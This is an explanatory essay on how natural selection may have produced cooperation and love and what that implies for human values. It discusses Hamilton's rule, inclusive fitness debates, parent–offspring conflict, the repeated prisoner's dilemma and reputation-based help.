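# The evolution of cooperation and love, and what it can tell us about human values

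## What an evolutionary explanation of cooperation and love claims

Since Charles Darwin, biologists have tried to use natural selection to explain why many animals help one another and why some, including humans, form lasting attachments to mates, offspring and friends. They relied at first mostly on observation, and later used mathematical models and experiments on the brain. Philosophers are interested because love and fairness are among the things people value most, and explaining where these values came from might seem to support or discredit them.

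The example of a parent getting up when a baby cries in the night is enough to introduce most of the distinctions needed for this subject.

One explanation of why a parent responds to a crying baby describes what happens in the parent. The crying is distressing, the parent loves the baby, and it is a relief when the noise stops. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct*, a study that recorded the brain's magnetic fields, found that adults' brains respond differently to infant and adult cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds, in regions that handle sound, emotion and movement, even in adults who are not parents. In mothers, hormones also play a part. According to the review *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives*, maternal behaviour in mammals emerges around birth as levels of estrogen, progesterone, prolactin and oxytocin change. Biologists call an explanation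 of how a trait works in a living animal a proximate explanation.

The other answer is about the parent's ancestors. A human infant cannot feed or defend itself, so parents who got up left more descendants than parents who kept sleeping. Whatever heritable dispositions made them get up therefore became common. This is an ultimate explanation, an account of why selection favoured the trait.

The proximate explanation, that the mother got up because she loves her son, is compatible with the ultimate explanation, that she got up because mothers like her left more descendants. Selection can only spread a disposition that affects behavior, so the ultimate explanation needs a proximate one, such as love. The common mistake is to treat the ultimate explanation as a hidden motive, as if the mother were secretly thinking about her genes.

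The biologist David Haig dislikes the word "ultimate". In *Proximate and ultimate causes*, Haig (2013) points out that biologists use "proximate" and "ultimate" to distinguish immediate causes from historical ones, but also to distinguish mechanism from function. His objection is fair, since "how did this come about?" and "what is it for?" can have different answers. But the word is well established, and it does little harm so long as it means only the reason selection favoured a trait.

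### Why costly help looked like a puzzle

Fitness is an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations, which biologists often measure by counting surviving offspring. It is different from health or happiness. Haig (2014), in *Troubled sleep*, cites a study of the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, in which more children died when births were closely spaced. The extra births more than made up for the deaths, so parents who spaced births closely had higher fitness even though they lost more children.

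Biologists define altruism by its effects on fitness, without mentioning motives. Behaviour is biologically altruistic if it raises another organism's fitness and lowers the actor's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Biological Altruism* gives several examples. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members who failed to feed that night. Sterile worker ants spend their whole lives caring for the queen's offspring. Vervet monkeys call out when they see a predator, which warns the others but draws attention to the caller.

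At first, it is hard to see how selection could produce the vervets' calls. Suppose calling lowers a monkey's expected number of offspring by *c* and raises that of every other monkey in the group by *b*. A monkey with *k* calling companions gains *kb* if it keeps quiet and *kb − c* if it calls too. However large *b* is, the quiet monkey does better by *c*, so quiet monkeys should replace callers. Darwin saw the same problem in human self-sacrifice, writing that the man readiest to die for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature".

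Darwin suggested that tribes whose members helped each other would beat other tribes. Richard Dawkins later called the problem with this idea "subversion from within". In a group whose members all give alarm calls, a single mutant that stays quiet gets the benefits without the risk and out-reproduces its neighbours. Since individuals are replaced much faster than groups are, quiet mutants are likely to take over the group before its advantage over other groups can count for much. Most biologists concluded in the 1960s that selection between groups was a weak force, though some have since argued that they dismissed it too quickly. The explanations most of them accepted were that help often goes to relatives, who are more likely than average to carry the same gene, and that help is often returned.

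Biological altruism is different from altruism in the everyday sense, or psychological altruism, which means wanting another's good for that other's sake. An animal can have either one without the other. A worker ant is as biologically altruistic as an animal can be, but it presumably wants nothing for anybody. A mother who keeps her own baby alive is usually not being biologically altruistic, because fitness counts offspring and she is raising her own. She may still care about the baby entirely for its own sake, so the benefit to her genes doesn't show that her love isn't real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* lists the standard explanations of biological altruism as candidate explanations of psychological altruism too, so selection may have produced genuine concern for others.

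### Love as bribery

The popular thesis about love goes much further. Anna Machin, an evolutionary anthropologist, gave a strong version of it in the Nautilus interview *Love Is Biological Bribery* (2022). She says love evolved to motivate and reward people for taking part in the relationships their survival depended on, with mates, children and friends. Cooperation is stressful, she argues, because people have to keep watching for cheats, so evolution produced "chemical bribery" in the form of four neurochemicals that give people a hit of joy in the right company and to which they become addicted. She compares it to giving her children a sweet for being good. She also calls it "a benign control" because, in her view, the only point of evolution is to pass genes down.

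This is really four claims:

1. Selection favoured bonds because they helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. It worked through reward: being with the right people feels good, and the feeling keeps the behaviour going.
3. Those rewards explain what people value.
4. The evolutionary explanation tells people what they ought to value, or what they will do next.

Each needs its own evidence, and someone could accept the claim about survival and reject everything after it.

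A reward signal is an innately specified brain response that marks an outcome as good or bad and so trains later behaviour. A parent's relief when a baby stops crying could well be one. But the brain responds to a cry within a fifth of a second, which is too early for the listener to be acting in pursuit of a reward. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* proposes that this early response readies the listener to act before conscious awareness. So selection may have led parents to respond to crying partly through reward and partly by more direct means, and experiments are needed to find out how much each contributes.

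The step from reward to values is longer. Human values here are what people care about for its own sake and endorse on reflection, as distinct from what gives them pleasure. Infant care illustrates the difference. In *Daily emotion in fathers and mothers*, Thomasen, Brams and colleagues (2026) prompted 227 first-time parents in Denmark for seven days during maternity and paternity leave to report what they were doing and how pleasant they felt, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, mothers felt less positive while caring for the baby than during other activities. For fathers the effect was uncertain. The study did not measure what the parents valued, and an average over a week can hide moments of great joy. Still, few of those mothers would conclude that the baby mattered less to them than whatever they enjoyed more. If reward explains their devotion, it must do so less directly than by making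 infant care consistently pleasant.

It is also possible that some values have little to do with innate rewards. People might conclude that the suffering of distant strangers matters by thinking about it, much as they reach conclusions in physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an open possibility even if natural selection produced the capacity for moral judgment.

The word "bribery" makes the thesis sound more cynical than it is. A bribe gets someone to do what they would rather not do. If selection shaped the parent's wish for the child's welfare, the parent had no prior preference for doing something else that the chemicals needed to overcome.

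Machin says that financially independent women still look for a protector and provider in a man, because the rules of mate choice are ancient and women have controlled their own contraception for only about 70 years. This prediction might be right, but it concerns conditions that did not exist when the rules evolved, so it could fail even if her account of the past is correct. The normative half of the claim has even less support, because biology alone cannot show that what evolved is good.

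### What would show that a trait is an adaptation

The claim about survival and reproduction is, in effect, that bonding is an adaptation, meaning a trait that spread because of its effect on fitness in past environments. *Adaptation*, a chapter in a volume edited by David Hull and Michael Ruse, quotes a definition by the philosopher Elliott Sober that is stricter about function. A trait is an adaptation for a task only if it became prevalent because there was selection for it, and only if its advantage was that it helped perform that task. Because this definition concerns why a trait spread in the past, the trait's usefulness today does not establish that it is an adaptation.

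A trait can instead be a by-product, which exists because it comes along with an adaptation. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Show*, retells an example from the biologist George Williams. A fox runs along its own tracks in the snow, and each trip gets easier because its paws flatten the snow. This is useful to the fox, but its paws are not adapted for flattening snow; they do it unavoidably. Parental care also has by-products. Feeding nestlings is an adaptation, but birds tend to feed whatever young are in their nest, including cuckoos, which rely on this tendency.

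Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, made the best-known case that biologists were neglecting such possibilities. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left over where a dome sits on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, the mosaics in these spaces fit so well that a visitor might think the architect created the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin complained that evolutionists stopped work once they had a story consistent with natural selection, even though "plausible stories can always be told".

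One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is roughly about jealousy. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The first time, the returning male attacked both the model and his mate, but the aggression later faded. Barash argued that males guard against adultery while it can still reduce their number of offspring. But each male saw the same stuffed bird three times, and may just have learned that it was a fake. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the model for the first time after laying, but he did not. When other researchers repeated the work with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. Those researchers then suggested that replacement females might be scarcer among eastern bluebirds, which would make both results adaptive. Gould and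 Lewontin asked what use a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

The traditional evidence that a trait is an adaptation is that it shows signs of design, and *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation* (2004) lists complexity, efficiency and universality among these signs. The vertebrate eye easily meets this standard because so many of its parts have to fit together for it to work at all, but behaviour is harder to judge this way.

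A trait's effects on fitness are more direct evidence. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* recommends following identifiable animals through their lives to see whether those with more of a trait survive and reproduce better. It also recommends continuing over several generations to measure how heritable the trait is, since selection can only work on heritable differences. The same data help show whether selection acts on the trait itself or on another trait that shares its genes. This evidence is limited in humans, because what raises fitness in a country with clinics and contraception may not be what raised it in the past.

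Comparing species helps us learn how a trait evolved, but two related species that both form pair bonds may have inherited the habit from a single ancestor, in which case they count as one piece of evidence rather than two. The order in which traits evolved also matters. If pair bonds evolved because infants needed two carers, the bonds should not appear in the family tree long before infants with that need.

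The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Adaptationism* insists above all on testing an adaptive hypothesis against its rivals, including non-adaptive ones, because different histories can lead to the same outcome. The claim that a trait is just a by-product needs the same testing, because it is also a claim about history. As *Consciousness at sea* notes, it requires an account of how development ties the by-product to the adaptation.

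Night waking in babies is one example. Haig defends an old proposal that infants wake at night as an adaptation for delaying the next sibling, because frequent suckling, especially at night, suppresses the mother's ovulation. This explanation doesn't require infants to intend the delay, only that those who woke their mothers left more descendants. Delaying a sibling could matter greatly to an infant's survival. In rural Senegal, 16% of children died in their second year if a sibling was born in that year, against 4% otherwise. The timing also fits, since infants' sleep becomes more broken after six months, about when mothers' fertility would start to return.

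Haig's cleverest evidence is genetic. A mother may have her next child by a different man, so that child is less likely to share the genes a baby got from its father than the genes it got from its mother. The father's genes therefore gain more from delaying the next birth. Some genes are active or silent depending on which parent they came from, and Haig predicts that among these, the paternal ones should promote waking and the maternal ones sleep. Babies with Prader-Willi syndrome, who lack the paternal copies of one gene cluster, suck weakly and sleep a lot. Babies with Angelman syndrome, who lack the maternal copies, wake frequently.

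That evidence makes the hypothesis much more than a plausible story, though it comes from two rare disorders that disturb more than sleep. *Night waking among breastfeeding mothers and infants* (McKenna, 2014), a reply by the anthropologist James McKenna, raises the rival possibility that night waking benefits both mother and infant. Another comment, *Essential tensions in infant rearing*, discusses Wied's marmosets, which conceive again within days of giving birth, just when their infants disturb their sleep most. Night nursing therefore does not prevent ovulation in that species, but marmosets breed unusually fast, which limits what they can show about humans. The hypothesis remains serious but is not settled.

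Research has found little support for the common belief that women are "hardwired" to wake to a crying baby while men sleep through, although it is easy to think of an evolutionary reason for such a difference. Aarhus University's *Myth busted* reports two studies. In the first, with 142 adults who had no children, women were about 14% more likely than men to wake to whisper-level sounds, whether the sound was a baby or an ordinary alarm. At higher volumes there was no significant difference. In the second, 117 first-time parents recorded their nights for a week, and mothers did three times as much of the night care as fathers. The researchers' modelling showed that the small difference in waking could not account for the large difference in care. They point instead to breastfeeding and to mothers taking leave first, which gives them more practice at soothing. Pregnancy and birth might still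 make mothers wake more easily, and the first study cannot rule this out because its participants had no children.

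## Models of help between relatives

The argument that quiet vervets replace callers assumed that a call helps callers and quiet monkeys equally. That assumption fails if the monkeys within earshot are mostly the caller's relatives. Relatives are more likely than other monkeys to carry the gene for calling, so carriers of the gene get more of the benefit, and their gain can outweigh the caller's loss.

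According to a well-known story, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane did some sums on the back of an envelope in a London pub in the 1950s and announced that he would lay down his life for eight cousins or two brothers. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *The Philosophy of Social Evolution*, finds no conclusive proof of this, but Haldane did publish a similar calculation in 1955. In it, a rare gene makes people jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning themselves. The rescuer's own child, brother or sister has an even chance of carrying the gene, so rescues save five copies for each one lost. The ratio is two and a half to one for a nephew and barely favourable for a first cousin. For a first cousin once removed, the gene loses more copies than it saves.

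Haldane thought such genes could spread only in small populations, where most children were close relatives of the rescuer. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton, who had been working on the problem as a graduate student, showed that they could spread wherever animals interact more with relatives than with others. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours help when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Suppose that helping costs one offspring and gives the recipient three. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so *rb* is 1.5, which is more than 1, and selection favours the help. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so *rb* is only 0.375 and selection opposes it. A cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring before the help paid.

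### Where the rule comes from

The modern derivation starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970, and van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, sets it out clearly. Give each animal a helping score *p*, which is 1 if it carries the gene for helping and 0 if it does not. (If many genes affect helping, the score can lie anywhere in between.) Let *w* be the animal's fitness, and write *p̄* and *w̄* for the population averages. Then

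*w̄*Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*)

Δ*p̄* is the change in the average score from one generation to the next. Cov(*w*, *p*) is the covariance between fitness and score, which is positive if animals with higher scores tend to have more offspring. The last term is the average difference between parents' scores and the scores they pass on, with more weight on parents who have more offspring. It is zero if inheritance is fair.

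An animal with fitness *w* and score *p* contributes its score to the next generation *w* times, so the new average score is the average of *w* × *p* divided by the average fitness, *w̄*. Subtracting the old average score, *p̄*, and multiplying through by *w̄* leaves the average of *w* × *p* minus *w̄* × *p̄*, which is the covariance of *w* and *p*.

Nothing so far is about helping. To bring it in, suppose that each animal interacts with one partner, whose score is *p′*, and that

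*w* = *w*₀ − *c·p* + *b·p′*

Here *w*₀ is the fitness of an animal that neither gives nor receives help. Helping costs *c*, and having a partner who helps is worth *b*. Real animals also differ by luck, but luck that has nothing to do with *p* drops out. Putting this into the Price equation gives

*w̄*Δ*p̄* = −*c*·Var(*p*) + *b*·Cov(*p′*, *p*)

because *w*₀ is the same for everyone, and the covariance of *p* with itself is its variance, Var(*p*), a measure of how much animals differ in their scores. Now define *r* as Cov(*p′*, *p*)/Var(*p*). The right-hand side becomes (*rb* − *c*)·Var(*p*). As long as animals differ at all, the variance is positive, so helping increases exactly when *rb* > *c*.

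*r* measures how much likelier a carrier's partner is to carry the gene than a non-carrier's partner, so it can be 1/2 between siblings even though humans share nearly all their DNA. In a simple organism that inherits its single copy of each gene from one of its two parents, suppose that 10% of the population carries the gene. Half the time, two siblings inherit from the same parent and therefore match. Otherwise, the sibling's copy is effectively a random draw from the population. So 55% of carriers' siblings carry the gene, against 5% of non-carriers' siblings, and the difference is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if 90% of the population carried the gene.

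The derivation also doesn't require animals to know who their relatives are. Haldane remarked that on the two occasions when he had pulled possibly drowning people out of the water, he had no time to make such calculations. Carriers' help only has to go disproportionately to other carriers, which can happen simply because animals stay near where they were born. But relatives that stay near home also compete with each other for food and space. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) describes a model in which this competition makes cooperation harder to evolve when there is less mixing, even though less mixing raises relatedness.

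### Inclusive fitness and double counting

Hamilton also defined a measure for the individual animal, which he called inclusive fitness. It is the number of the animal's own offspring, minus those it owes to help from neighbours, plus the offspring its behaviour gives to others, each multiplied by the animal's relatedness to the recipient. An animal that behaves as if it were maximising this quantity will help relatives exactly when Hamilton's rule favours doing so, at least if the effects of different animals' help add up.

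It is easy to forget to subtract the offspring that an animal has because others helped it. Suppose that an altruist gives up one offspring so that its full siblings can have 1.5 more between them. Altruists tend to have altruistic siblings, so on average an altruist also receives help worth half of 1.5, or 0.75. Someone might add this to the value of the help it gives, which is also 0.75 (1.5 times a relatedness of 1/2), and conclude that altruism will spread because the net gain is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. But this counts the same offspring twice, once for the animal that had them and once for the animal that helped. The correct calculation includes only the help given, and the result is a net loss of 0.25 (0.75 − 1).

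Biologists still disagree about whether inclusive fitness should subtract the offspring an individual has because of others' help. Fromhage and Jennions proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which leaves out the subtraction. One of their reasons was that a termite queen cannot breed at all without workers, so if the subtraction removes all offspring produced with help, her inclusive fitness is zero and selection should never favour becoming a queen. Wild and West reply that the subtraction removes only offspring due to help that is unusual for the population. A queen who swapped roles with a worker would lose all her own offspring and gain only those of a related worker, so inclusive fitness does favour being a queen. This reply seems right, so the termite example is no reason to abandon inclusive fitness.

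### The dispute over how general the rule is

In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in *Nature*. Wilson had once been one of its main proponents. They wrote that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", and Nowak told The New York Times (2010) that the theory was "precisely like an ancient epicycle in the solar system", one of the extra circles that astronomers needed when they put the Earth at the centre. The best-known reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe, Alcock and colleagues, 2011), had 137 authors and called inclusive fitness "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019) still found no consensus.

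*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) attributes mathematicians' sharp disagreement over the rule to the two sides' different definitions of *b* and *c*. Under the counterfactual definition, *c* is what an animal would lose by switching from not helping to helping, and *b* is what its partner would gain. Under the regression definition, *b* and *c* come from the slopes of the straight-line formula for *w* when it is fitted as closely as possible to the whole population.

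With the counterfactual definition of costs and benefits, Hamilton's rule can wrongly predict that help will not spread. In one of van Veelen's examples, two animals that both help have 3 offspring each, and two that both refuse have 2 each. If only one helps, the helper has 0.1 and its partner has 3.1. In a population of non-helpers, an animal that starts helping therefore loses 1.9 offspring (*c*) and gives its partner 1.1 (*b*). Since *rb* is less than *c* even between clones, the rule predicts that help will not spread. But if relatedness is 3/4, a rare helper has another helper as its partner three-quarters of the time. It averages 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 2.275 offspring, against 2 for everyone else, so help spreads. The rule misses the extra 1.8 offspring that each animal has when both help, beyond the sum of the separate effects of helping.

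Fitting a regression to the same population gives a cost of about 1.13 and a benefit of about 1.87. With these values, *rb* − *c* is 0.275, which is exactly the helpers' advantage. The regression version is correct for any population because it is true by arithmetic. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. Anyone who has a state-by-state breakdown of the votes already knows the result, so the breakdown doesn't predict it. Likewise, anyone with enough data to calculate the regression already knows whether helping increased.

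Birch still thinks the regression version is useful for organising explanations. If a behaviour lowers the lifetime reproduction of the animal that performs it but selection made it spread, then *rb* must have been positive, so a full explanation has to include why carriers' help went to other carriers. This constrains explanations of altruism, even if it predicts nothing by itself. A rival approach organises the same facts in terms of selection within and between groups.

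### One rule for each way of helping

Van Veelen (2025) shows that the algebra behind the usual straight-line regression also works with any formula that includes a constant and a term for the animal's own score. Each formula produces its own version of Hamilton's rule, and every version always gives the right direction of selection. This is true even of a version that leaves out the partner and only compares how many offspring helpers and non-helpers have. Biologists therefore don't need relatedness to get the direction right. They use Hamilton's rule because it separates the effect of an animal's own behaviour from the effect of its relatives' behaviour. By the same reasoning, they should use a richer rule when the straight-line version combines different effects.

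In the example above, the missing piece is an interaction between the partners. Adding a term for it gives a rule that the biologist David Queller proposed in 1985:

*r*₀,₁*b*₀,₁ + *r*₁,₁*b*₁,₁ > *c*

Here *b*₀,₁ is the benefit of having a helpful partner, *b*₁,₁ is the extra benefit when both animals help, and *r*₀,₁ is ordinary relatedness. The new quantity *r*₁,₁ is Cov(*p*, *pp′*)/Var(*p*), which measures how strongly carrying the gene is associated with being in a pair where both help. The table applies both rules to the example, with a relatedness of 3/4.

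| | Helpers very rare | Helpers nearly universal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line rule: cost *c* | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| Straight-line rule: benefit *b* | 1.87 | 2.13 |
| Interaction rule: cost *c* | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Interaction rule: benefits *b*₀,₁ and *b*₁,₁ | 1.1 and 1.8 | 1.1 and 1.8 |
| Helpers' advantage under either rule | 0.275 | 0.725 |

Both rules give the correct advantage. But the straight-line rule makes the cost of helping appear to fall and its benefit appear to rise as helping spreads, even though the consequences of helping any given partner are the same in both columns. Van Veelen treats such shifts as a sign of using the wrong formula. With the interaction rule, the costs and benefits stay the same, and only *r*₁,₁ changes, from 0.75 to 1.

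Help can also have diminishing returns. A chick's first few feeds may save its life while later ones add little, and too much food might even do harm. The mathematician Benjamin Allen, in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, gives the rule for a case like this, where fitness depends on the partner's score and also on its square:

*b*₀,₁*r*₀,₁ + *b*₀,₂*r*₀,₂ > *c*

The first term is the ordinary one. In the second, *b*₀,₂ is the effect of the squared score, which is negative if returns diminish, and *r*₀,₂ is Cov(*p*, *p′*²)/Var(*p*), the association between an animal's score and the square of its partner's. The extra term matters only for help that comes in degrees. If animals either help or don't, their scores are 1 or 0, and squaring changes neither. A straight line fitted to data that rise and then fall could show almost no benefit from help, even if moderate help was very beneficial.

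The editors of the journal *eLife* first called van Veelen's paper valuable but "not entirely new", and after revisions called it a landmark. One reviewer noted that others had occasionally added terms to Hamilton's rule since Queller, but thought a systematic treatment very useful. Another objected that the paper was improving the fit of a result that was already exact. That objection misses the point, since the rule without relatedness is exact too. The more serious worry is that biologists already struggle to estimate one benefit and one cost in the wild, and the new rules require more estimates. Allen adds that the new rules, like the straight-line regression, do not predict the outcome of selection.

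The argument matters much less for explaining how family bonds evolved than its tone suggests. Both sides accept that selection can favour help because it goes to relatives, even when it reduces the helper's own reproduction. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, report that Nowak and his co-authors, when pressed, said they had never meant that relatedness was unimportant.

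### Tests in the wild

*Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* (Bourke, 2014) collected 12 studies that estimated *r*, *b* and *c* in natural populations, mostly of insects. Researchers usually estimated relatedness from genetic markers and compared the offspring of helpers with those of animals that bred alone. In ten of the studies, helping reduced the helper's own offspring. The benefits to relatives outweighed this loss in five of those ten, including white-fronted bee-eaters that help at other birds' nests and male wild turkeys that help a dominant male court females. In three more, the benefits outweighed the loss only in some years or group sizes. One case was neutral, and one did not satisfy the rule because the workers, which were bees, gained too little through their relatives to make up for not breeding.

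The mixed cases are the most informative because they suggest that relatedness alone does not decide whether animals help. In the paper wasp *Polistes annularis*, a female can start a nest alone or join other females. In 1977, a drought year, joining did not satisfy Hamilton's rule at any group size. In 1978 it did in groups of two or three, but not in groups of four or more. Bourke suggests that the drought made shared nests less productive, which lowered *b*. In a carpenter bee, guarding a shared nest satisfied the rule in 1986 but not in 1987, when other bees rarely tried to take nests over and a female nesting alone therefore did better.

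Replying to his reviewers, van Veelen dismissed all 12 studies as misguided because the regression version of the rule cannot fail, which leaves nothing to test. This looks too harsh. Bourke describes *b* and *c* as differences between an animal's offspring number with the behaviour and without it. That is much closer to the counterfactual definition, and a rule that uses that definition can fail. But van Veelen is right that a study which assumes a linear relationship cannot show that the relationship is nonlinear. The estimates also leave out some later breeding. A female wasp that neither helps nor nests this year may breed next year, and a one-season study will miss those offspring.

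### Parents and children

Parental care is the plainest case of help between relatives, and the rescuer's own child was among the first on Haldane's list. A parent is as closely related to a full sibling as to its child, since *r* is 1/2 for both. Helping a child differs from helping a sibling mostly in *b* and *c*. A feed that takes very little from an adult can keep an infant alive, while an adult sibling can rarely gain so much from help.

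A mother's children already count towards her own fitness, but one can instead follow the gene from her to them and use a relatedness of 1/2. Both methods give the same answer, provided the children aren't counted twice.

A mother who gives more to one child often has less to give another. Let *b* be what a child gains from another month of nursing and *c* what a future sibling loses by it, both measured as chances of survival. The mother has a relatedness of 1/2 to each child, so selection on mothers favours nursing while ½*b* > ½*c*, or *b* > *c*. The child has a relatedness of 1 to itself and only 1/2 to a full sibling, so selection on children favours demanding milk while *b* > ½*c*. Suppose *c* stays at 1 while *b* falls as the child grows and can eat other things. From the time *b* drops below 1 until it drops below 0.5, selection favours mothers who stop nursing and children who keep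 demanding milk. If the next baby will have a different father, the relatedness between the children is 1/4 and the disagreement lasts until *b* falls to 0.25.

The biologist Robert Trivers worked out this idea, known as parent–offspring conflict, in 1974. Haig's prediction about night waking uses the same reasoning. A baby's relatedness to a half-sibling with the same mother is 1/4, the average of 1/2 for genes from the mother and 0 for genes from the father.

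The same logic applies to squabbles between siblings. If sharing lowers one child's fitness by 1 and raises its full sibling's by 1.5, selection favours parents who insist on sharing. It also favours children who would rather not share, because half of 1.5 is less than 1.

The theory that explains why parents love their children also predicts that this love has limits. A mother who gave everything to her first child would have nothing left for the others, and would probably leave fewer descendants than one who limited what she gave. Selection favours conflicting behaviour in mothers and children, but the model does not predict how much they actually quarrel or who usually wins.

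These models also don't show whether any of this happened. The inequality for nursing shows that a gene for demanding more milk could spread if it arose, the demands worked, and the costs and benefits were about right. Showing that relatedness did affect the evolution of helping takes other evidence, such as comparisons between species. The comparative studies that Bourke reviews link cooperative breeding to monogamy, which makes more of the young in a family full siblings. A toddler's tantrums during weaning fit the model very well, but they would fit it just as well if they were a by-product of being hungry and not yet able to argue.

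## Models of cooperation between non-relatives

Hamilton's rule does not explain why an animal would help an unrelated partner, however much the partner would benefit. Yet friends and human mates are usually unrelated, and they do a great deal for each other. Most models of such help assume that the helper gets something back from the partner, from others who hear about the help, or through the success of the helper's group.

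### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The difficulty is easiest to see in a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to help the other, without knowing what the other will do. A player who helps loses *c* = 1, and the partner gains *b* = 3. The table shows one player's payoff, which in biology stands for fitness.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player helps | 2 | −1 |
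| Player refuses | 3 | 0 |

Refusing is better by 1 whatever the partner does. But if both players refuse they get nothing, when they could have had 2 each.

Trivers proposed a solution in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). If the same two individuals keep meeting, one that fails to return help may lose more in future help than it gains by cheating. Ten years later, Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod formalized this idea in a version of the game where, after each round, the two players have a probability *w* of meeting again. They concentrated on tit-for-tat, a strategy of helping in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

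Suppose that everyone plays tit-for-tat except for one player who always refuses. A game lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average, so two tit-for-tat players earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each. The refuser gets *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat players therefore do better if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* > *b* − *wb*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. Here, the chance of another round must exceed 1/3. If it is 0.9, tit-for-tat players earn 20 each and the refuser earns 3. If it is only 0.2, they earn 2.5, less than the refuser's 3. The same threshold applies to a player who alternates between refusing and helping. Axelrod and Hamilton showed that if neither of these two strategies can beat tit-for-tat, no other strategy can.

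Constant refusal is also stable, though. A single tit-for-tat player among refusers loses 1 in the first round of every game and never gets it back. Tit-for-tat can get started if its players meet each other occasionally. With *w* at 0.9, a tit-for-tat player gains 20 from a game with another and loses 1 in a game with a refuser, so tit-for-tat players come out ahead if more than one in 21 of their games is with each other. Families could have provided the first clusters of tit-for-tat players, in which case reciprocity may have begun among relatives and spread outwards.

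Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for playing the game, and Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won both times. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code for the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which is much like tit-for-tat but has ways of ending cycles of retaliation, won 31%. The field also suited tit-for-tat, because the entrants knew that it had won the first tournament and many of them wrote programs that would cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's entry ranked highest of the originals, in 16th place, and most of the strategies above it had been developed by automated training.

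Probably few animals play anything like this game. Trivers's examples were fish that clean other fish, birds that give alarm calls, and humans. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, point out that neither animal example depends on withholding help from cheats. A grouper benefits from not eating its cleaner because the cleaner can clean it again. A bird's alarm call may spoil the hunt and teach the predator to go elsewhere, which helps the caller even if no other bird ever calls. They consider firm evidence of strict reciprocity in animals rare, and even the vampire bats' blood sharing is disputed, since bats also help relatives and choose their partners. Romano, Saral and De Dreu (2025), in *Reciprocity evolves more readily in competitive than cooperative socio-ecologies*, cite many cases of animals matching each other's cooperation, from hermaphrodite worms to mammals.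 But two animals might also cooperate at similar levels because they face the same danger or shortage.

### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Suppose one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players accidentally refuses to help. In the next round the other retaliates, while the first goes back to helping. The first then retaliates in turn, and so on. They take turns earning 3 and −1, an average of 1 per round instead of 2, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves them both refusing. In the long run, according to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, they do no better than two players who choose at random. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of coming out wrong, tit-for-tat lost its lead and the average rate of cooperation in the tournament fell from 75% to 65%.

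One remedy is to forgive some refusals. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes a generous tit-for-tat that helps after a refusal with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two-thirds in this example. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if that went well and otherwise changes. If one of two such players refuses by mistake, it gets 3 and so refuses again, while its partner, who got −1, switches to refusing. Both now get 0, so both go back to helping in the next round. The weakness of this strategy is that, with a partner who never helps, it still helps every second round.

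Mistakes also reveal differences between strategies that otherwise look alike. If no one makes mistakes, a player who always helps does exactly as well among tit-for-tat players as they do. Unconditional helpers can therefore become common by chance, and players who never help can then exploit them. So tit-for-tat is not, strictly speaking, an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that no rare alternative can displace. Leimar and McNamara report that many strategies do meet this strict definition when players sometimes make mistakes, but they are less sure that real animals often play such games.

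### Reputation and the choice of partners

People often help someone they may never meet again. This can benefit the helper if others hear about it, and Nowak gives a condition much like the one for repeated games. Let *q* be the probability of knowing a partner's reputation. Suppose helpers help everyone except those they know to be refusers. In a group of helpers, each gives and receives help, and earns *b* − *c*. A refuser in this group gets help only from those who don't know the refuser's reputation, and earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Helpers do better if *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, or *q* > *c*/*b*. With the same numbers as before, people need to know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time. If they know it half the time, helpers earn 2 and refusers 1.5.

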